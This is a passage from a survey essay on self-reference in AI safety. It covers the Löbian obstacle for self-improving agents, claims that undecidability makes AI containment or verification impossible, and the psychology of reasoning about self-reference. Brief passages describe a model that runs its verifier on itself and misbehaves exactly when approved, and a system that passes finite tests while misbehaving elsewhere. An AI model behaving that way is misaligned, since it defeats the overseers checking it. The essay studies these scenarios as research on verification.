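1. If the successor takes b, it has proved b → G.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true, so b → G is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does, the goal is achieved.

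The agent can prove the first step by inspecting the successor's code. The second step requires □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, the system proves this only for actions for which it already proves b → G. A general proof that the successor's theorems are true would amount to the system proving its own soundness.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" requires an agent to be able to trust a successor because of its general properties, without predicting exactly what it will do. The agent could instead check every action the successor might take, but that would defeat the purpose of building one that can find plans its maker can't foresee.

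Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for a design that looks especially safe. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. To suggest a different action, this component must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback, and a simple checker verifies the proof. If the system's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than its fallback. People find this argument convincing, but the agent can't apply it to a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that the theorems are true.

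Adding the missing assumption as an axiom makes the problem worse. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a system with an axiom stating that whatever *this very system* proves is true. Such a system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it would then prove, absurdly, that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy of all.

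### A chain of weaker successors

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard formal system for set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can justify building a successor that uses T₆, which can justify building one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify another successor this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand successors before the chain ends.

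A parent agent can trust everything its successor proves only if the successor's formal system lacks something the parent's has, although we would normally want a successor to be at least as capable as its maker. Such trust requires the parent's system to prove that the successor's is consistent. If the successor's system included all of the parent's, this would also prove the parent's system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

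But the chain doesn't have to end if the agents settle for less than complete trust. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which trusts the next about one class of statements. These say that some property holds at every step, where a computer can check each step separately. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" can have this form if the environment is computable. Fallenstein and Soares also show how to express a comparison of long-run payoffs in this form, if later payoffs count for less. An agent that moves along the sequence can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

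### The procrastination paradox

The obstacle looks like a defect in formal logic, and it is tempting to think that any sensible agent would simply trust itself. Fallenstein and Soares show why this would be dangerous. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button at some point, and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons:

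- Suppose I don't press the button now.
- At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found a valid argument that it will get pressed later anyway.
- In both cases the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now.

At the next step the agent reasons in the same way, so it never presses the button. The trouble comes from the second line, where the agent assumes that any argument it accepts in the future will be correct. An agent that uses ZFC can't make this assumption about itself, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects a ZFC agent from the procrastination paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

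The same thing can happen with theorems. In an infinite line of mathematicians who all reason in the same way, each could accept a theorem because the previous one accepted it. They would all have followed their rule, but nobody would have proved the theorem. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a form of trust that rules this out. An agent may take an action if it has proved that the action is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that its safety is provably provable, and so on for any definite number of levels. Each appeal to a previous mathematician adds a level, so the actual proof can be at most that many steps back. But the agent can't use a result if it knows only that *some* number of levels is enough.

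Several proposed repairs have failed this test. *Vingean Reflection* reports that "Marcello's Waterfall", one of the solutions in the 2013 paper, trusts itself enough to put off its goal forever. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox, as does parametric polymorphism, another solution from the paper. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically avoid the problem, since Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others that has almost the same one. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to indefinite delay.

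One can also blame the agent's goal. Pressing the button after any finite number of steps is worth as much as pressing it now, but never pressing it is worth nothing. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that one could probably prove the agent acts well if its goal had no such jump in value, for instance if later rewards counted for less. That would be a simple fix for the button, but the commenter also asks whether there is any length of time such that a wonderful civilisation lasting that long, then dying, would be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone who answers no has a goal with the same kind of jump.

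### Does the obstacle rest on a bad definition of trust?

Some critics think the obstacle comes from demanding a proof of soundness, since people trust their own reasoning every day without one. One of them argued on the forum LessWrong that soundness concerns the relation between a logic and the world, so the logic cannot prove it about itself. On this view, anyone who uses a logic already believes, from outside it, that its theorems are true. An agent can extend the same belief to proofs by other agents, which removes the obstacle.

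The main objection in the comments was that the belief has to affect the agent's decisions somehow. If the agent uses a logic L and also believes that L is sound, it in effect reasons in a stronger system, L′. It can trust a successor that uses only L, but not one that also has the belief, so it still can't trust a copy of itself. If the belief is instead "L together with this very belief is sound", it amounts to the self-trusting axiom, which leads to inconsistency. And if the belief doesn't change how the agent reasons, the theorem still applies to the agent.

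The critic answered that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This is a good answer if the successor only proves theorems, because an agent that believes in L from outside can use the results. It doesn't help if the successor must also choose actions and build further successors, because it then needs the same outside belief as its maker. The critic is right that proof is not the only basis for trust, but did not describe an agent that relies on another basis and escapes the theorem.

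### Belief logics that avoid Löb's theorem

Another approach changes the rules for belief so that Löb's argument fails. Philosophers and game theorists often use a logic in which BX means "the agent believes X". Ahrenbach points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) that the standard rules for B include the three properties of □ that Löb's theorem needs. One of these, internal necessitation, corresponds to *positive introspection*, the rule that if the agent believes X, it believes that it believes X. If an agent follows the standard rules and can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs.

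Under the standard rules, the agent also never believes a falsehood such as 0=1. But the agent believes this rule too, so by the same argument as in Gödel's second theorem, it believes 0=1, which is a contradiction. The problem is even worse in the standard logic of knowledge, which has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

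Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with a weaker rule, that the agent believes X only if it considers it possible that it *knows* X. A small counterexample shows that Löb's theorem no longer follows. The drawback is that an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, but Ahrenbach thinks this suits humans and human-like agents, who don't have perfect insight into their own minds.

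This repair isn't available to an agent whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of PA, because PA automatically satisfies the counterpart of positive introspection. The new logic removes an inconsistency from models of belief, but Ahrenbach doesn't prove that an agent with this logic would trust a successor, and no one has yet used it to construct a tiling agent.

### Logical induction

Since the obstacle depends on proofs, an agent might avoid it by using probabilities. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. To trust its successors, such an agent needs probabilities for statements about computations it hasn't finished, including its own. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide them, because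 it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does not assume that you know every logical consequence of your beliefs. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if you break them, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and are certain to lose money on. But a bookmaker who has worked out more mathematics than you can always win your money, even if you have been perfectly reasonable. Logical induction therefore requires only that your beliefs are not easy to exploit, judged by how long a betting strategy is to describe and how much computation it needs. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade, and adjusts them as the programs find weaknesses. Demski and colleagues report that the resulting beliefs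 have many desirable properties, including some that concern reasoning about oneself.

Logical induction still has two serious weaknesses as a basis for decisions. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute better ones, so they are a poor guide for a decision theory that relies on an agent's initial beliefs. It also doesn't solve the troll bridge problem. According to Demski, an agent based on logical induction may cross the bridge safely many times, earning 10 each time, until it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing. Demski's post omits the proof of this case. Some readers doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that has seen only finitely many proofs, and the bounded version of the theorem resolves this doubt only for agents that meet its conditions.

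### Tiling results since 2024

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define trust in terms of preference instead of proof. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. They apply this definition to *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. In one of the theory's two versions, the agent chooses a complete policy for all situations at once. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

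In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

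Demski and colleagues prove that this second agent never strictly prefers to modify itself either, provided that such conflicts don't arise and several other assumptions hold. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must know which decision rule it follows, but not which actions the rule will select. The most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of how well a future choice will turn out is at least as high as if it had already worked out the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches, and so far they have only conjectures about how to extend them to agents with limited computing power.

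*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal research notes, tries to relax the chess-move assumption. It argues that if the agent's estimate is too low by some amount, the apparent advantage of modifying itself is at most that amount, so the error would not grow through the proof. But the agent would fully trust itself only if it learned to reduce the error to zero for every modification it might consider, and the notes do not show that it would learn this.

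In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should accept a modification only if it comes with a proof, and argues that progress in software verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting. The proposal resembles Fallenstein and Soares's design with a fallback and a checker. If the checker and its formal system stay fixed, the program never has to prove them sound. The Löbian obstacle returns only if the program tries to replace the checker with one at least as strong.

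## Arguments that self-reference makes safe AI impossible

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about successors that reason as it does. Several authors have used related theorems to argue for the much stronger claim that nobody can ever contain, verify or fully trust an advanced AI system. These theorems are correct and well known, and the risk is drawing conclusions that don't follow from them, whereas in most of the earlier cases people guessed wrong because they didn't know the relevant theorem.

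### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops. Suppose somebody offers a program called `tester` that reads any program's source code and always answers, correctly, either "halts" or "never halts". By Kleene's recursion theorem a program can obtain its own source code, so we can write:

```
def Contrary():
    if tester(Contrary.source) == "never halts":
        return
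    while True:
        pass
```

Contrary halts at once if the tester outputs "never halts" and loops forever if it outputs "halts". The tester is wrong either way, so no such tester exists. Alan Turing proved a theorem of this kind in 1936.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Alan Turing's result on the halting problem. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything at all. "Halts on every input" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

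The proof uses the same trick. Given a procedure that supposedly decides whether programs have some property, one can write a program that runs the procedure on its own source code. If the answer is yes, the program behaves like one without the property, and if the answer is no, it behaves like one with it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version, in which a model runs the verifier on itself and misbehaves exactly when the verifier approves it.

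### What the theorems leave open

Here is a program that halts for every whole number n:

```
def countdown(n):
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
    return 0
```

Because n drops by one on each pass, it must reach zero. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, not one that works for a particular program. For any single program, a trivial procedure gives the right answer, because either "print yes" or "print no" is correct, though it can be hard to know which.

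For every sound formal system, there are programs that run forever even though the system can't prove that they do. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, a program that searches for a PA proof of 0=1 runs forever, but PA can't prove this. If a sound system could prove it for every program that runs forever, we could solve the halting problem by running each program while searching for a proof that it never halts. But a designer doesn't have to build a program whose behavior the system can't prove.

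Melo and colleagues mainly propose building programs from a finite set of parts that have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many programs that provably have the property, with no need to test arbitrary ones. For example, an ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks.

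They also suggest a filter. Suppose a network called `model` estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat, but sometimes returns numbers outside the range from 0 to 1:

```
def filtered(picture):
    y = model(picture)
    if 0 <= y <= 1:
        return y
    return 0
```

If `model` halts, the result lies between 0 and 1, whatever `model` contains. No procedure can decide for every possible `model` whether its output would stay in that range without the filter, but the filter makes that decision unnecessary. A filter for harmful outputs would need a test for harm in place of `0 <= y <= 1`, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this test is the main difficulty. The filter also controls only what the program returns, so it doesn't protect against a model that can affect the world in other ways while it runs.

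As people sometimes point out, the halting theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. But a computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and Melo and colleagues reply that checking them all would take a much larger computer, whose own behaviour would then need checking. The proof about `countdown` avoids this problem because it doesn't check the states one by one.

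### Do human minds surpass every machine?

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, gives its basic form:

1. Let S be all the mathematical sentences that I accept, including the axioms of PA.
2. Suppose my mind is equivalent to a machine. Then a machine can list S, and the consequences of S form a formal system.
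3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G that this system can't prove.
4. By going through Gödel's reasoning, I can see that G is true.
5. So G belongs to S after all, which is a contradiction.

Step 2 is only a supposition, and step 3 is correct if the system is consistent. Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. PA proves this conditional too, so a machine can get just as far. To go further, I would have to know that everything I accept in mathematics is consistent, and Frege's experience with Basic Law V illustrates the difficulty. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960.

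Lucas replied that people who discover a contradiction give up one of the beliefs behind it, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to derive every statement. But when people correct the mistakes they find, that doesn't show that none are left, and a programmer can write a machine that corrects its mistakes the same way.

Step 4 also assumes that I can write G down, which requires a complete description of the machine I supposedly am. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument could show at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which one. C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would infer that everyone else's mind surpasses his.

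Schwarz adds that we may not even be able to reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, so I would not know it. Therefore I don't know it, which makes it true. I have proved the sentence from premises that I seem to know, so I ought to know it, yet the proof shows that I don't. This paradox does not assume that minds are machines. The easiest way to avoid it is to deny that following the proof gives me knowledge of its conclusion, but step 4 of Lucas's argument relies on the same kind of inference from proof to knowledge.

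A commenter replied that this paradox may be a form of the liar paradox, because knowledge implies truth. If we replace "I know A" with "A is true and the sky is blue", similar reasoning "proves" that the sky isn't blue. Schwarz largely accepted this. He had also offered a version about belief, which doesn't imply truth, but conceded that it has a gap. The paradox is therefore a less secure objection than Putnam's, which relies only on the fact that nobody has established that their own beliefs are consistent. None of these replies shows that minds are machines.

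### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting theorem directly to AI safety. They consider a procedure Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans. A containment strategy would use this procedure to block every harmful run and allow all others.

Suppose a procedure called Harm could decide whether any given program will harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation, then carries out an instruction that harms people. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can solve that problem, Harm can't exist.

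This proof is correct, but the result depends on requiring the supervisor to answer correctly for every program and to allow every harmless run. A cautious supervisor could refuse to run HaltHarm because it contains a harmful instruction, or run it and stop it when it reaches that instruction. Either way, the supervisor needs to recognise a harmful action but doesn't need to know whether T halts. Recognising harmful actions may be extremely hard in practice, but not because of the halting theorem.

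Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program and may receive any input. If such a system also carries out whatever program it receives, including harmful ones, then no procedure can decide for every input whether it leads to harm. But a system can simulate a program without acting on the result. A filter like the one above still works if `model` can run any program, as long as it stops after a fixed time.

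Their strongest argument is a reply to this kind of proposal. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express every computable procedure, and would take in the state of the world. They think restricting it enough to verify it would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. But using a Turing-complete language doesn't prevent verification, since `countdown` is written in one, Python. They are right that nobody has such a proof for a system that acts freely in the world, but the halting theorem doesn't show that none is possible.

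As an illustration, they mention about 40 Turing machines with only five states that researchers believed, but could not prove, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every five-state machine with a proof that it checked in the proof assistant Coq. The general problem, for machines of every size, remains undecidable.

Fox objects that containment isn't a semantic property. A machine might write a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before producing a harmless output. Containment then depends on how the machine computes as well as on its output, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and Fox concludes that it is an open question whether containment is decidable. This objection answers Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, but not their HaltHarm argument. If running T on I leaks nothing, a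 program that runs T on I and then publishes a secret violates Fox's definition exactly when T halts. A universal test for containment is therefore unlikely even on Fox's definition.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But even if some questions about a system have no general solution, others may be easy to answer, such as whether its filtered output lies between 0 and 1.

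### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The argument of Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, allows an AI system to answer "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It is *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

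They prove that no system has all three. Let A be an accurate system, and use it as the tester in Contrary. If A answered "never halts", Contrary would halt and A would be wrong. So A never gives that answer, and Contrary runs forever. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that Contrary never halts. A cannot give that answer, so it is not human-level.

The definition of trust is crucial, because the human "proof" takes A's accuracy as a premise. Without that premise, people can prove only that if A is accurate, Contrary never halts, and A could prove this too. But A can't answer "never halts", because giving that answer would make it false.

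The result also does not depend on a difference between humans and machines. A second AI system that trusts A could solve the problem, and a person would be in A's position if a program waited for that person's prediction and then did the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not claim that human reasoning is strictly superior. Their definition of "human-level" is also very demanding, because a system fails it by missing a single problem, even one designed around that system.

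They show that the result doesn't depend on infinite running times. For any time limit T, people who trust A can prove in a few lines that a certain program will not halt within T steps, but A must abstain on it unless A runs for almost T steps. Similar results hold for finding a route through a finite network and for systems that give probabilities. If A always finishes and its probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones, A always abstains on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. Teaching A the missing answer produces a new system with its own Contrary.

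Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that, despite these results, an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs that call a general-purpose AI system may become common, so this kind of self-reference might arise in practice. If it does, developers could treat a "don't know" answer as a refusal, or forbid programs from consulting the verifier that judges them.

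### Verifying a system that changes itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that neither finite hardware nor repeated checking avoids the problem. The argument relies on Rice's theorem for a fixed system with unlimited inputs, and on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot for finite systems. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. The paper grants that any single finite structure can always be checked, but points out that the check can be hopelessly slow.

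The paper criticises Melo and colleagues on these grounds. Their restriction to programs that halt makes each system checkable but gives no guarantee across all finite configurations. The disagreement is mainly about what a guarantee has to cover. A developer who wants to verify one design doesn't need a procedure that works for all of them.

The paper's main new result is about self-modification, modeled as a rule that turns each program into its next version. For a large class of such rules, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the present one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The paper concludes that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if it eventually stops changing what it computes.

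This conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is about a procedure that must work for every program, while the conclusion is about a single system. As a counterexample, suppose a program is safe if it always returns an answer. Each new version runs the previous one, then returns the answer plus 2 if the answer is even and loops forever if it is odd. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since, for example, it turns a safe program that always returns 1 into one that never answers. But if the first version always returns 0, later versions return 2, 4, 6 and so on. Each version computes something new, and a short proof by induction shows that all of them are safe.

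Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor able to judge everything a general system might do would itself be general and equally hard to verify. A supervisor that only checks proofs avoids this, since a small fixed program can do that job. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that attaching proofs to actions keeps verification fast and that limiting the permitted modifications can keep the theorem from applying, but counts both as sacrifices because the system loses some improvements and some safe actions whose proofs are too long. These losses are real, but they fall far short of showing that safe AI is impossible.

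Another of the paper's theorems matters more in practice. If a verifier approves any system that behaves correctly on a finite set of test inputs, a system can pass every test and misbehave on every other input. The theorem assumes that the verifier can't reason about the code in the way we reasoned about `countdown`. But developers rely heavily on behavioural tests to evaluate large neural networks, and the warning is justified for those tests.

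### Checking one's own interpretation of the rules

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers an AI system that has to verify its own understanding of written principles. The claim is that this takes too long, not that it is impossible. In Young's example, each of three terms has two possible meanings:

| Term | One meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
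| Helpful | do what users request | serve their best interests |
| Honest | state no falsehoods | actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | share nothing externally | record nothing |

Doing what users request requires the conversation history, so it can't be combined with recording nothing. Correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight possible combinations satisfy both constraints.

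Young defines self-verification as deciding whether at least one consistent combination exists, and proves that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into terms and constraints. The difficulty comes from the search, not from self-reference, because the self-referential statement in the definition is only the claim that its own constraints have a solution.

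The definition also places the difficulty in a task that a deployed system would usually not have to do. A system that has already adopted an interpretation only needs to check it against the constraints, which Young's own proof shows is quick. Even the example belongs to an easy class of problems. Each of its constraints links only two terms, whereas the hardness proof needs constraints that link three, and there is a fast method for problems with two-term constraints, however many terms they contain in total.

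Young infers that if a system quickly answers complex questions about its principles, it can't be verifying its interpretation completely. But NP-completeness concerns how the worst-case time grows as problems get larger, assuming, as most experts believe, that no fast general method exists. It doesn't set a minimum time for a particular set of rules, and if the rules stay fixed, developers can do the search once in advance. Young's best reply is that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for inputs that a system handles badly.

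A consistent interpretation may still not be the intended one. Young therefore proposes testing whether all consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that this stricter test is even harder. The example fails it because its five consistent combinations include both meanings of every term. Young recommends writing principles that depend on each other as little as possible, in forms such as "if these conditions hold, then this follows", so that a program can check them by working through one consequence at a time.

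## What the wrong guesses have in common

Most of the false predictions in logic, computer security and decision theory depend on one of five mistaken steps:

| Mistaken step | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrolling a loop into an infinite regress when a fixed point closes it in finitely many steps | Audiences predicted that two FairBots defect, because a proof of cooperation seemed to need infinitely many stages. |
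| Taking "neither answer leads to a contradiction" to mean "nothing settles the answer" | Henkin's sentence looked as if it could equally well be provable or unprovable. |
| Confusing what is true, provable and provably provable | □X → X is true for every X if PA is sound, so it seems that PA should be able to prove it. |
| Reading "if" as cause and effect when the statement is true only because its condition is false | In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as a reason to take the $5. |
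| Stretching "no method works for every case" into "no method works for this case" | Some authors conclude from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. |

In three of the rows, people mistake the failure of one method for a fact about the system. Tracing FairBot's steps never reaches an answer, looking for contradictions doesn't decide Henkin's question, and no general procedure verifies every program. In each case, a different method may still work. The belief that no test could expose Thompson's back door is a similar mistake, since he argued only that reading source code is not enough. The errors about provability and "if" arise differently, because the technical meanings are so close to the everyday ones that people switch between them without noticing.

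Frege's mistake doesn't fit any of the rows well. He adopted a plausible general principle and didn't check it against a condition like Russell's.

### An "easy" example with the wrong answer

People who know Löb's theorem well can still make these mistakes. Critch and colleagues make one in an example labelled "easy", in which DIMCID, a program that defects only if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", meets a program that always cooperates. They conclude that both cooperate. This seems obvious because the opponent never defects, so the "if" statement looks false.

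Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID, given a large enough budget, defects against every opponent. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID tries to prove a statement that is false only if both programs cooperate, so the statement is equivalent to "p or q".

1. Suppose p has a short proof.
2. Then "p or q" also has a short proof, because it follows from p.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects, so p is true.
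4. So if p has a short proof, p is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p has a short proof.

The argument never uses q, so it holds for any opponent. "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true here only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate.

Critch and colleagues use Löb's theorem in the same section to show, correctly, that two DIMCIDs defect against each other. They may have overlooked the theorem in the easy example because a program that always cooperates doesn't look circular. But the circularity is in DIMCID, which searches for proofs of a statement about its own move.

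### What a failed search does not show

With a limit on proof length, truth and provability become even easier to confuse. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three statements about a sentence X and a budget k:

- X has no proof of at most k symbols.
- The negation of X has a proof of at most k symbols.
- The system proves that X has no proof of at most k symbols.

In a sound system, a search for a proof of X will fail if X is false, or if a short proof could show that the search fails. But a failed search doesn't mean that either of these is true.

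Their program AntiBot shows why. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but its shortest proof in the system is longer than k symbols.

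This matters when one program's move depends on the failure of another program's search. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's. It cooperates with FairBot at every budget. The obvious guess is that FairBot cooperates in return, but nobody yet knows whether it does. To cooperate, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search, which has the same budget, will fail. Whether such a proof exists depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that the system has no short contradiction.

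### How beginners understand recursion

Psychologists have studied simpler kinds of self-reference than provability, such as *recursion*, where a procedure calls itself. By the early 1980s, researchers were studying how beginners learn to program, for example in *An in-depth study of the cognitive behaviour of novice programmers* (Kahney, 1982). In *Children's Mental Models of Recursive Logo Programs*, Kurland and Pea (1983) asked children with a year's experience of the programming language Logo to think aloud about recursive programs.

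According to George (2000), in *Experiences with Novices*, research has found that experts use a "copies" model of recursion, while novices have various inadequate models, especially a "loop" model. The difference is easy to see in a short program:

```
def show(n):
    if n > 0:
        show(n - 1)
        print(n)
```

In the copies model, `show(3)` starts a separate copy, `show(2)`, and waits for it to finish before printing 3. The copies finish in the reverse of the order they started, so the program prints 1, 2, 3. Someone with the loop model thinks `show(n - 1)` sends the computer back to the first line with a smaller n, so they expect the program to never reach `print(n)` and print nothing.

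The usual mistake about FairBot is almost the opposite, because the audiences turned a loop into an endless series of nested copies, whereas beginners turn a series of nested copies into a loop. The copies model is the right one for running programs, and two programs that simply simulate each other would start new copies forever. It fails for FairBot because a proof about a program doesn't have to follow the program's steps. Research on beginners therefore doesn't directly explain the experts' error. The two errors are alike only in that people apply a familiar picture of how a program runs to a case it doesn't fit.

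### Knights and knaves

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, each speaker is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. The solver works out who is which from what they say. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) notes that a computer can check the answers by treating each speaker's identity as a true-or-false variable. Lance Rips (1989) and Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne (1990) used such puzzles to study how people reason about truth and falsity.

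"I am a knave" works like the liar sentence, because neither a knight nor a knave could say it. "I am a knight" works like the truth-teller, because either could say it, so it doesn't tell us what the speaker is. But Elqayam, Evans and Handley (2005), in *The Limits of Supposing*, report that people tend to treat "I am a knight" as true. They normally judge "I am a knight and snow is white" to be true, but "I am a knave and snow is white" to be neither true nor false.

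Their explanation is that people first suppose that the speaker's description is correct, and look for alternatives only if this leads to a contradiction. When the speaker claims to be a knight, they find no contradiction and stop there. A claim to be a knave leads to a contradiction whether they suppose it is true or false.

This resembles the second mistaken step, in that people don't distinguish a possible answer from one the facts establish. But it doesn't explain the usual error about FairBot. Like the truth-teller, "FairBot cooperates" can be supposed true without contradiction, so someone who stopped there would predict cooperation. Most of the audiences instead predicted defection, usually because of the regress argument.

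### How people understand "if"

Psychology gives a better explanation of the errors about "if". According to Elqayam and colleagues, people usually call "if it rains, I will take an umbrella" true if it rains and the speaker takes an umbrella, false if it rains and the speaker doesn't, and irrelevant if it stays dry. In formal logic, the statement is true whenever it stays dry.

Their experiment lets us test the difference numerically. The 94 participants, none with formal training in logic, read statements such as "If I am a teacher, then I live in Emerald City" and figures for two cities. In one version, 150 teachers lived in Emerald City and 450 in the other city, and each city had 200 doctors. In another version, each city had 2,000 doctors. Participants estimated how likely the speaker was to be telling the truth.

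On the logical reading, the statement is false only for the 450 teachers in the other city. It is true for 55% of the people in the first version and 90% in the second, because it is true for every added doctor. Participants' estimates of truth didn't change significantly with the number of doctors, but they rose with the proportion of teachers who lived in Emerald City, as expected if people suppose the speaker is a teacher and ignore everyone else.

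Half the design replaced "teacher" with "knight" or "knave". Elqayam and colleagues expected the paradoxical condition "if I am a knave" to stop people reasoning about probabilities, so that they would give both truth and falsity a 0% chance. But average estimates of truth followed the same pattern as for "knight", about 10 percentage points lower. The researchers suggest that some participants gave zeros while others ignored the paradox.

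Ignoring cases where an "if" statement's condition is false works well in everyday life. It fails for agents that act on logical proofs, because those cases make the misleading statements provable. This could explain why spurious proofs seem so strange and why the DIMCID example looked easy. It can't be the whole explanation, since logicians and computer scientists know how formal "if" works and still sometimes overlook its effects.

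### How many levels people use

Number-guessing games test how far people follow reasoning of the form "I think that you think". In the version that the economist Rosemarie Nagel made well known in 1995, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If they all work this out and choose 33, the best choice is about 22, and so on down towards 0. Nagel found that many first-round choices were near 33 or 22, the results of one or two steps of this reasoning.

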